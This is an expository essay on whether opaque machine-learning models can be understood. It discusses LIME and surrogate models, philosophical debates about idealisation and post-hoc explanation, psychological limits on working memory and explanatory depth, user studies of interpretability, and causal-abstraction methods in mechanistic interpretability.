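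However, "simple" in these experiments means simpler than most of the alternatives, and no function of seven inputs takes much more than 128 bits to describe. A large network with the same bias towards simple functions will tend towards the simplest one that fits its data, but if the data contain millions of unrelated facts, even that function will have a long description. A network's function can therefore be vastly simpler than a random one and still have a description much too long for a person to understand. The results from small networks are compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons.

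How quickly the error falls as explanations get longer matters more for human understanding than whether a complete short explanation exists. Rao defines a function that gives the smallest possible error for each length of explanation. For tic-tac-toe, the error reaches zero after three rules. For a random system with ten inputs, it is still above a quarter at 170 bits and reaches zero only at about the length of the full table. Lillicrap and Kording claim that for Go, the error keeps falling slowly over a very wide range of lengths. Nobody knows the shape of this curve for a large network, and it can't be calculated exactly in general because no program can find the shortest description of everything. Researchers can build a small model and measure how often it disagrees with the large one. This shows how accurate an explanation of that length can be, but it can't rule out a better explanation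 of the same length.

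## The view that a simple model of an opaque model can give understanding

Even if a large network has no short and complete account, people may learn something about it from an incomplete one. Engineers often build such accounts by running many inputs through an opaque model, recording its outputs, and fitting a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to them. A person can follow this legible model, which stands in for the opaque one. Because it is fitted to the opaque model's outputs rather than to the facts, a good copy repeats the opaque model's mistakes.

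Some legible models cover every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how a user can reason with such a model directly instead of querying the opaque one. Other legible models give only local explanations. LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") is a well-known method for building them, and it does not require access to the opaque model's internals.

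### Explaining one spam comment

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. A textbook chapter, *LIME*, applies it to a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about which words a comment contains, and it is too deep for anyone to follow. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. To explain this prediction, LIME deletes words from the comment at random and runs the filter on what is left.

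| Words left | Probability of spam | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The weight is the share of the original seven words that remain (counting the winking face as a word), so versions closer to the original count for more. LIME then fits a formula that starts from a fixed number and adds a further number for each word present. It chooses the numbers that make the squared errors, multiplied by the weights, as small as possible in total. The user decides how many words the formula may contain. If she allows only one, the best formula for these five versions is

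probability of spam ≈ 0.17 + 0.82 × c

where c is 1 if "channel!" is present and 0 if it is not. This formula fits all five versions exactly, so the weights make no difference. They would matter if a sixth version contained only "my channel!" and the filter gave it 0.50. The three versions with "channel!" would then have different probabilities, and the formula would have to use their weighted average, 0.91. The number for "channel!" would drop to 0.74. Without weights it would drop further, to 0.66, because a version that had lost five of its seven words would count as much as one that had lost a single word.

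The formula shows that the filter treats this comment as spam because of "channel!" and that the other words hardly matter. It doesn't show much about other comments. The filter passes "PSY is a good guy", and LIME gives every word in it a weight of zero because no deletion changes the classification. Since LIME never adds words, it can't show what would have made the filter classify that comment as spam.

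In general, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how poorly g approximates the opaque model f near the chosen case, π sets the weight of each nearby input, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The sum has the same form as description length, with the opaque model's outputs in place of the data.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people learn anything from these explanations. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, one of which mislabeled a husky in snow as a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the pictures LIME picked out, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Anyone who knows that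 the classifier relies on snow can predict how it will label a new photograph, which is part of understanding it. But this classifier had one simple fault, and a large network's answers may not have such a simple cause.

### Fleisher's argument from idealisation

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the main philosophical argument for legible models. He starts from the fact that scientists learn from models they know to be false. For example, biologists explain how vampire bats could evolve to share blood with bats that have not fed by modelling sharing as a repeated game between two bats, in which each does better in the long run by returning favours. The model falsely assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove other influences, such as the shuffling of genes, that would hide the benefit of returning favours.

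Fleisher argues that a legible model relates to an opaque model as a scientific model relates to nature. Like nature, an opaque model has far too many causes for anyone to follow, and LIME picks out a few that matter to the person asking. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, so an explanation can reasonably ignore what would happen if her income were ten times higher.

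He concludes that a legible model can give real understanding even though it works differently from the opaque model and sometimes gives different answers. Scientific models also differ from nature in both ways.

LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the model's answer. Fleisher compares this to the way the ideal gas law sets to zero the forces that make no difference. This comparison is weaker than the others. A physicist knows that the forces are not really zero and knows when she can ignore them, but a person looking at a greyed-out ear cannot tell without further checking whether the ear made no difference or LIME missed its effect.

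Other philosophers have doubts about the comparison with science. Fleisher notes that Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues saw the same resemblance and took it as a reason to doubt that most of these methods give understanding. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares short rule lists to the very simple "toy" models that scientists use, but argues that they pose a new problem for theories of understanding because their target is different. This difference partly helps Fleisher's case. A model of a spam filter should be easier to check than a model of how bats evolved, because anyone with access to the filter can try it on another thousand comments, while nobody can rerun evolution.

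### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because if the simple model always agreed with the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. If the simple model agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and Rudin thinks people who can't tell which explanations are wrong should trust neither model.

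The first part of this is right for readable models that cover every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes methods that force the two models to agree on every input of interest. If the resulting model is readable, people can use it instead of the opaque one. But a local model can be exactly right about the inputs it covers and still be unable to replace the opaque model. The formula for the spam comment matched the filter on all five versions, but it would be useless for sorting other comments.

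The 90% figure is also less worrying than it sounds, because anyone who can run both models on a case can check whether they agree and discard the explanation if they don't. Rudin's more serious point is that two models can agree for different reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. The formula could then match the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS produces them. She would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

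Rudin recommends using models that people can read from the start. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of the methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

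Rudin's advice is hard to fault where a readable model does as well as an opaque one, because the rules a person reads are the rules that make the decision. It applies less to photographs, where she accepts that deep networks are much more accurate, although she thinks engineers can make parts of them readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that she would ban opaque models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. A deployer might be able to prove this for lists of up to three rules by searching through them all, but it would be very hard to prove for readable models in general.

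### Reasons and rationalisations

Some critics think a simple model gives a rationalisation of an opaque model's answers, like the respectable reason a person makes up after deciding on instinct. They think this because engineers build the simple model afterwards, from those answers alone. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that the result is "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the opaque model works.

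In one of Rudin's examples, a network labelled a photograph as a Siberian husky, with a flute as another possible label. Maps meant to show which parts of the photograph the network used were almost identical for the two labels. An explanation that would look the same whatever the answer does not show why the network gave this one. LIME's formula for the spam comment does better, because if the filter had reacted to "Christmas" instead, the formula would have contained "Christmas". The formula approximates the filter's outputs for comments similar to this one, but does not describe how the filter produces them.

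Users may not notice when an explanation is misleading. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people trust explanations too readily, and they show in a user study that explanations can deceive even when they follow recommended practice. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes designers as having to choose between explanations that match the model but that nobody can use, and readable stories only loosely connected to what the model did.

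Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that human experts rationalise too. Studies by Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasoning they report. People still rely on experts with good records. This is a good reason to rely on an opaque model with a good record, but it doesn't support the post-hoc explanations of that model. Similarly, a doctor's good record is a reason to believe her diagnoses, but it doesn't show that her account of how she reached them is true.

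Oh's other two ideas are more useful. "Mediated understanding" means scientists learn about the world by going back and forth between a model's behaviour, a method for explaining it, what they already know, and experiments. "Bounded factivity" means an explanation has to be true only within limits that its users state.

Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of the networks drew attention to fat cells, among other things, so the researchers measured the tissue. They found that fat cells were closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. The measurements, rather than the explanations, provided the evidence. Oh admits that bounded factivity does not yet include a way to measure how tight the limits should be.

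### The opaque model and the world

A legible model can help people understand the opaque model or the part of the world that the opaque model is about. In the wolf experiment, the students learned that the classifier relied on snow, which helped them understand the classifier but not wolves.

Conversely, a simple model can be wrong about an opaque model but still teach someone something true about the world. Suppose a network identifies cancerous moles by their colour, and the dark moles in its photographs usually have ragged borders. A simple model that includes only border features might wrongly represent the network as detecting ragged borders. A doctor who learned from it that ragged borders are a warning sign would still have learned something true about moles.

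Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a very accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation does not show how the world works. One of their examples is a set of networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label a patient's left or right side. These markers helped the networks tell sick patients from healthy ones because the two groups' X-rays came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

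Testing at a new hospital won't always reveal such a fault. If sick patients everywhere lay in a different position from healthy ones, a network that relied on position would do as well at every hospital as one that recognised the disease. To tell them apart, researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that puts everyone in the same position. Both methods require some knowledge of the disease.

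Oh and Jin add that two models can agree on every possible input and still work differently inside, so a simple model that perfectly predicts an opaque model's outputs may still not show how the opaque model works. Similarly, Sarkar (2022) points out in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that astronomers accurately predicted the planets' positions for centuries using epicycles, or circles moving on circles, around the Earth. A faithful explanation of their model would describe paths that the planets do not follow.

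This argument shows that good predictions don't guarantee a correct account of how something works, but that is true of every scientific theory, including Newton's. Scientists still count success under new conditions as evidence for a theory. If a network kept detecting the disease after hospitals changed how they positioned patients, that would be some reason to think it had picked up on the disease itself. Oh and Jin would call this outside evidence, and they accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test in ways like this.

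Readable models don't remove this second problem. Rudin's three rules show exactly how the list makes its predictions, but not why people commit crimes.

### What defenders of legible models still have to show

Whether a falsehood does harm depends on what people want to know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by treating an explanation as a simple model that answers a chosen set of questions about causes. The explanation's score is its average error over those questions, so someone has to decide which questions to include and how much each counts.

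On this approach, a falsehood is harmless if correcting it would not noticeably change the answers to the chosen questions. ProPublica's formula may correctly predict which groups get high scores from COMPAS, and its falsehood is harmless for that question. But if COMPAS does not use race, the formula seriously misleads someone who asks whether a man's score would change if only his recorded race changed.

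Defenders also need to show how people could tell when an explanation is wrong. This is difficult with LIME when the inputs are tables of numbers. The textbook chapter *LIME* reports that the method's standard program chooses the size of the neighbourhood by a rule with no clear justification, and that a different size can make a feature seem to lower a prediction instead of raising it. Repeating the random sampling can also change the explanation. Fleisher grants that different methods often give conflicting results about which features matter. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, finds that the distortions in leading methods fail as idealisations, though she suggests remedies. Oh reports a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at how a model will behave, while methods designed for a specific task can do much better.

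Researchers can check a local explanation by using it to predict the opaque model's answers to new inputs of the kind they care about, and then running the model on those inputs. This takes seconds for the spam filter, but to check a claim about diabetes, they have to study the tissue again.

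## How much complexity a person can hold in mind

A legible model is useful only if a person can reason with it, so its designers need to know how complicated it can be. Psychologists have been measuring this limit since the 1950s. Their experiments show that people can hold only a short account in mind at any one moment, but bits are the wrong unit for measuring how much they can hold.

### Seven items or four chunks

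George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* explains that Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person has learned to treat as one unit. The twelve digits 911 007 101 123 are only four chunks for someone who knows the American emergency number and James Bond's number.

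The estimates differ partly because people repeat things to themselves. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Zhijian Chen and Cowan prevented this. People then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a learned pair, so they remembered twice as many words with pairs.

People can repeat back about eight digits or nearly six concrete words. Eight digits carry about 27 bits, but six words drawn from a list of 1,000 carry about 60, so the limit is not a fixed number of bits. It also depends on the kind of material. People can hold four or five colours in mind, but only one or two shaded cubes.

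Chunks can contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of paragraphs, which contain phrases made of words, which are made of letters. Experts have larger chunks. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, cite a 1973 study in which William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people chess positions for a few seconds. Expert players rebuilt the positions from memory much better than novices because they saw familiar groups of pieces where novices saw individual pieces. Most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

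These limits apply to what a person can hold in mind at one time, not to everything she knows. Her account of a subject can be very long if she never needs more than a few pieces of it at once. This supports the philosophers who think people can understand through long accounts, but only for subjects that can be broken up this way.

### Four variables at once

Some problems can't be split up in this way. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Freshness and flavour then interact. If the gap between the two preferences also depends on whether the cake has icing, three variables interact, and nobody can say how much freshness matters without knowing both the flavour and whether the cake has icing.

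Graeme Halford and colleagues used problems like this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data. Each participant saw a bar chart of invented results and had to complete a written description to match it. Every variable had two values, so a chart with four variables needed 16 bars. The researchers compared each four-variable problem with a pair of three-variable problems that also had 16 bars in total, to check that any extra difficulty didn't come just from the number of bars.

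Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. A University of Queensland (2005) press release quotes a typical comment on the four-variable problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". A later study of the same task, *Disentangling cognitive from perceptual load using relational complexity* (2021), also concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from the reasoning rather than from how much people have to look at.

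The charts stayed in view, so participants did not have to remember the data. Raemon (2019), in *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory"?*, asks how much diagrams and whiteboards can help with such a limit. These tools store the variables, but the person still has to combine them. She can work through the problem in steps, or replace several variables with one, as drivers do when they think of distance and time together as speed. But someone who thinks only about speed can't see how a longer distance would change the time.

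The limit is probably not four for every person and task, since the study tested 30 people on one unusual task, and an expert may have learned to treat two variables as one. But the result helps quantify Páez's objection that seeing every weight in a network would not help much because the network's inputs interact. If people lose track at about four or five interacting variables, they cannot follow thousands directly. A long list of separate effects is much easier to follow, because a person can consider them one at a time.

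### A mental language of rules

If people can hold only a few chunks in mind, they should find things easier to learn when a few familiar rules describe them. Jacob Feldman tested this in 2000 with concepts defined by logical formulas. He found that people had more trouble learning a concept when its shortest formula was longer.

Consider eight objects that are red or blue, square or round, and large or small. Each of these concepts picks out four of them:

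- Red objects. The formula mentions one feature.
- Red squares and blue circles. The formula mentions four.
- Objects with an odd number of the features "red", "square" and "large". Using only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest formula mentions ten.

The third concept is much shorter, with only three mentions, in a language that has a connective for "one or the other, but not both". Feldman's result therefore depends on which connectives come naturally to people. As with the Sheffer stroke, a description that is short in one vocabulary can be long in another, so psychologists have to work out which vocabulary people use.

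*A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) proposes a language for describing sequences of two tones, A and B. Its instructions are to stay on the same tone, switch to the other, or repeat something a given number of times, including patterns that themselves contain repeats. In this language, AAABBBAAABBB is no more complex than AAABBB, although it is twice as long.

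Participants heard a sequence of tones many times and then had to notice when one tone was wrong. The first experiment used ten sequences of 16 tones. The longer a sequence's shortest description, the worse people did on a score that combined speed and errors, with a correlation of 0.98. People caught only 41% of the wrong tones in the most complex sequences. The correlation fell to 0.63 for sequences of 12 tones. With six tones, description length made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for how often each tone followed the other. People seem to compress a sequence mainly when it is too long to hold in memory tone by tone.

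Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, extended this idea to real melodies. Their model of a learner builds a library of small programs, such as "start at D and go up three steps" for the notes D, E, F, G. The learner has limited storage and can try only a limited number of programs before choosing one, so it may miss a short description even when one exists.

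The researchers asked 96 people to learn melodies in segments of about 15 notes, recall each segment, and finally predict how the melody would continue. In recall, people got 46% of the notes wrong, compared with 83% for random guessing and 64% for a method that predicts each note from the one before. Their most common identifiable mistake was to replace part of a melody with a simpler pattern. They also tended to slow down where the model predicted a new program would start.

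This model described recall better than four rivals for 53 of the 96 people. It did less well on the predicted continuations, where its estimates of each person's error rate correlated only 0.23 with the real ones. It still helps explain why experts and novices disagree about what is simple. A pattern already in a person's library takes little effort to store, so the order in which they learn things affects what they find easy later.

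These experiments are good evidence that people compress what they remember. They don't show that compressing something means understanding it, because a person can remember a melody perfectly without knowing why the composer wrote it that way.

### When a simple account only feels like understanding

People also prefer simple explanations when they have very little to remember. In 2007 Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain an imaginary alien's two symptoms, which could come from one disease that caused both or two diseases that caused one each. People preferred the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to accept two.

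Suppose one alien in 1,000 has the disease that causes both symptoms, and one in 20 has each of the other two diseases. If those two are unrelated, one alien in 400 has both, so two causes are two and a half times as likely as one. Preferring one cause is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how common the diseases are, but it is a mistake to keep that preference after seeing figures like these. Lombrozo's participants accepted two causes when the figures clearly favoured them.

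A simple account can also make people think they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

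*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people in total. The reason for the drop in ratings is less certain, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. Struggling with an explanation may therefore make people more modest in general, rather than show them a gap in what they know about zips.

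Part of the illusion may come from the fact that people who know how to operate a device can mistake this for knowing how its parts work together, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI system. A student with an AI tutor is at particular risk of this because she always has a clear answer within reach.

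*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes most people's explanations of the world as coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that scientists' explanations may not be so different. Keil thinks science works because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) adds that every scientific explanation has gaps, and that the illusion is failing to notice them. Heck recommends that scientists expose these gaps by committing to precise predictions before testing them.

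The same advice applies to legible models. A person who reads three clear rules about an opaque model may feel that she understands it even if the rules are wrong, so designers need to test what she can do with the rules.

### Showing people how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. For some, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while for others it used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group could see the formula, which multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results. The other half saw only the model's prediction.

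Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose nearly all of them so that both models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in people's behavior therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

Of the four groups in the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst. The eight features did not interact, but using the formula still took eight multiplications and a sum, so a model can be too much work to use even when people can see all of it.

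The simple, visible model did not help people make better use of its predictions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw this model strayed from its predictions about as much as people given the hidden eight-feature model did, although they would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

The most surprising result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom and made no adjustment for the odd combination, so their prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used prices closer to the American average.

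The later experiments suggest that people missed the model's mistakes because the formula distracted them from the apartment's unusual features, rather than because seeing the arithmetic made a bad prediction look justified. When participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

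These results show that predicting a model's answer and telling when it is wrong are separate skills, and that a readable model can make people better at the first but worse at the second. They don't count against Rudin's advice to use readable models, because her team found errors by studying their models at length, while these participants were members of the public pricing a dozen apartments.

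### Predicting a model without seeing inside it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how simple the model was, while Popowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict a complicated model if it followed a simple idea. Popowski's team showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts from Twitter (now X), ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. Participants studied the feed, practised on ten pairs of posts with feedback, and then predicted which post the algorithm would rank higher in 30 new pairs. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

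Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the algorithm's concept was available, compact and aligned. An available concept comes easily to mind, people can treat a compact one as a single idea, and the algorithm applies an aligned one as the person would. Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. One ranked posts by number of likes and another by date. The other three used AI models to rank posts by how toxic, how factual or how well written they were, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rating factuality and writing quality.

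Participants were right 85% of the time with these five algorithms and 54% of the time with the other 20. The two groups did not overlap. The hardest of the five to predict had an accuracy of 79.6%, while the easiest of the rest had 61.6%. The failures included algorithms that are simple to program:

| Condition not met | Example |
|---|---|
| Available | Ranking posts by the share of their punctuation marks that are commas |
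| Compact | Ranking by writing quality, but reversing the order for posts on one side of the median number of likes |
| Aligned | Ranking by likes, after swapping some posts at random |

Counting commas takes a few lines of code, while GPT-4o is far too large for anyone to follow. People could still predict the rankings based on its ratings of writing because they already knew roughly what good writing looks like.

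This result is partly true almost by definition, because anyone who identifies a concept can predict an algorithm that applies it exactly as a person would. The discovery is that many people identified the concept from examples within minutes. With the five algorithms that met all the conditions, 61% of participants gave a description that closely or completely matched the actual rule. With the other algorithms, fewer than 1% did. People whose description matched completely predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, so finding the rule was much harder than using it.

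This also limits what the study shows about compactness. Someone who learned the rule about writing quality and likes from its designers could probably apply it, since it has only two parts, but the participants had to discover it themselves in a short session. When their first idea failed, many added features, such as dates, views or mentions of particular politicians, but they rarely said how these combined. People with completely wrong descriptions did little better than chance, however many features they listed.

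The test was also easier than real life in one way, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can predict what a complex machine will do, though the account of it they hold in mind may have to be compact.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some participants predicted well for the wrong reasons. In the posts that Popowski and colleagues used to test the ranking by likes, the post with more likes always had more views, replies and reposts too. A person who thought the algorithm counted views could therefore get every answer right, but she would wrongly expect a post that gained a thousand views and no likes to rise. In another group, the algorithm ranked posts by first-person pronouns. Two people predicted that ranking almost perfectly by putting posts of certain ages lower, though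 the algorithm did not use age.

A researcher can't tell these people from those who found the real rule by their scores on ordinary cases. The researcher has to change one feature, keep the others fixed, and ask people what will happen. This tests whether they know what the ranking depends on, which is a large part of understanding why one post is above another.

Even the right concept leaves some questions open. "It puts well-written posts first" is a good answer to someone who asks why her post is near the bottom. It doesn't explain how GPT-4o recognises good writing, or why it rates a particular post low when most readers admire it. Popowski and colleagues accept that people often need to know how a system works inside to detect its errors.

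Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to confuse snow with wolves. Someone who assumed that it recognised wolves would have predicted its answers correctly on photographs like those it was trained on. People already have a compact concept of a wolf, and it fit those answers. But the assumption would have failed on the first husky in snow, and the person could not have foreseen this from the earlier successes.

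In all these cases, people predicted a model's behavior by using a concept they already had. This helps less with the models that scientists most want to learn from, which are valuable because they do things people cannot. A meteorologist may know that a weather network is trained to forecast rain, and have a clear idea of what rain is, but she can't use that idea to work out where the network will predict it. By de Regt's test, she would need an intelligible theory that lets her see roughly what follows from today's conditions. If the network has found patterns that meteorologists have no concepts for, somebody has to discover those concepts before she can use them.

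## Whether simpler models of neural networks preserve how they work

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such concepts by trying to work out which computations a trained network carries out. They often write their findings as a short program, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". A LIME formula only has to approximate the network's outputs, but the program should also describe the steps that produce them.

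Researchers can already see every weight and multiplication in a neural network, but they lack a simpler account of the steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when such an account is faithful to how the network works.

### Swapping inner states

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the theory with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add a and b first and then add c. If the network does the same, the values of some of its units partway through the calculation should stand for a + b.

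To test this, researchers run the network on (3, 4, 5) and record the values in the part they think stands for a + b. Then they run it on (1, 2, 6), which normally gives 9, but halfway through they replace the values in that part with the recorded ones. If the program describes the network, the answer becomes 13, because the network now adds 7 to 6.

Other answers would count against the program. The network would still answer 9 if it didn't use that part. It would answer 12 if the part stood for the total of all three numbers, and 10 if it stood for b + c. A single swap might give 13 by luck, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. The match is exact if the program and the network agree after every possible swap. Otherwise, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the share of swaps on which they agree measures how close the match is.

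An older method, probing, trains a small model to read a quantity such as a + b from the network's state. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that the network never uses. Swapping was supposed to avoid mistaking such information for part of the network's computation, because replacing information the network doesn't use should not change its answer.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". One network, based on Google's language model BERT, got 88% right, and its internal states partly matched a program taken from logic. The other got 46% right and showed no such match. Geiger and colleagues presented this as an answer to doubts like Lillicrap and Kording's about explaining complex networks, though the match was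 only partial and the sentences came from templates.

### Programs that fit part of the time

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the three-number program on GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 layers. They trained it until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without a mistake. Up to the fourth layer, they could find a separate part of the state for each number, but by layer 11 they could find only the total.

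In the layers between, none of the programs that start by adding two of the numbers fitted well. "Add the first two" came closest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. Within the same layer, the network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

A program that passes 70% of the swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading. To address this, Pîslar and colleagues use several programs and assign each input to one that fits it. Any inputs left over go to a trivial program that gives the right answer but doesn't describe the steps that lead to it. The trivial program passes every swap, so a high score means little unless researchers also report how many inputs the other programs cover.

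They did this for a second copy of GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". When they required every swap to succeed, no single program covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination of programs covered 75% and another 88%. When they let a fifth of the swaps fail, each program covered every input.

The 88% is impressive, but part of it comes from making the account longer. The account leaves out eight of the 64 inputs, and specifying which eight takes about 32 bits unless they follow a rule. A complete list of the network's true-or-false answers takes only 64 bits. This comparison is a little unfair, because the combined program also describes steps inside the network. Still, an account is much harder to understand when it needs a long list of where it applies.

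According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), research into how neural networks work is slow, requires specialists, and has so far been confined to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. One reason is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't label the units one by one.

### When every program fits

Before making a swap, researchers need a mapping that shows which part of the network's state represents each variable in the program. They rarely find a single unit that holds a + b, so they usually look for a direction, a weighted sum of many units' values. A mapping that uses only such sums is linear, but more complicated mappings are possible.

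Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping between program and network can be arbitrarily complicated, any program for a task matches any network that performs the task. The theorem requires that the network is large enough for the program to fit, that no two inputs put a layer in the same state, and that every answer is reachable from each layer. They argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models.

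This can happen with the adding network. Suppose it adds b and c first, but someone wants to show that it starts with a + b. Every input leaves the network in a different state, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the state and supply the correct value of a + b. After the swap, the mapping has to convert "a + b is 7, and everything else is as it was for (1, 2, 6)" back into a state of the network. It can use any state from which the network will answer 13. The program then passes the test perfectly, but only because the mapping has done the addition.

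Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". They compared Pythia language models with a program that checks the order of the names. With a complicated mapping, the program matched the models on 100% of the swaps, even when the models still had random weights and could not do the task at all. With a linear mapping, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task.

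The complexity of the mapping therefore has to be limited too. People want a short program because they hope it will help them understand the network, but a short program is easy to find if the mapping can be as complex as needed. Anyone who measures such an account by description length should therefore count the mapping as part of the model. For an untrained network, the mapping would make up nearly all of the length.

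Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Allowing only linear mappings could miss part of how a network works, since some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way no linear mapping captures. Even a fixed limit on complexity may not leave a single mapping. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same program can line up with the same network in more than one way.

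Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of running a program, ordinary physical objects run all sorts of programs. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network runs any program that matches it under some mapping. But they deny that every such match explains what the network does, because a good explanation should also help people predict what the network will do in new situations.

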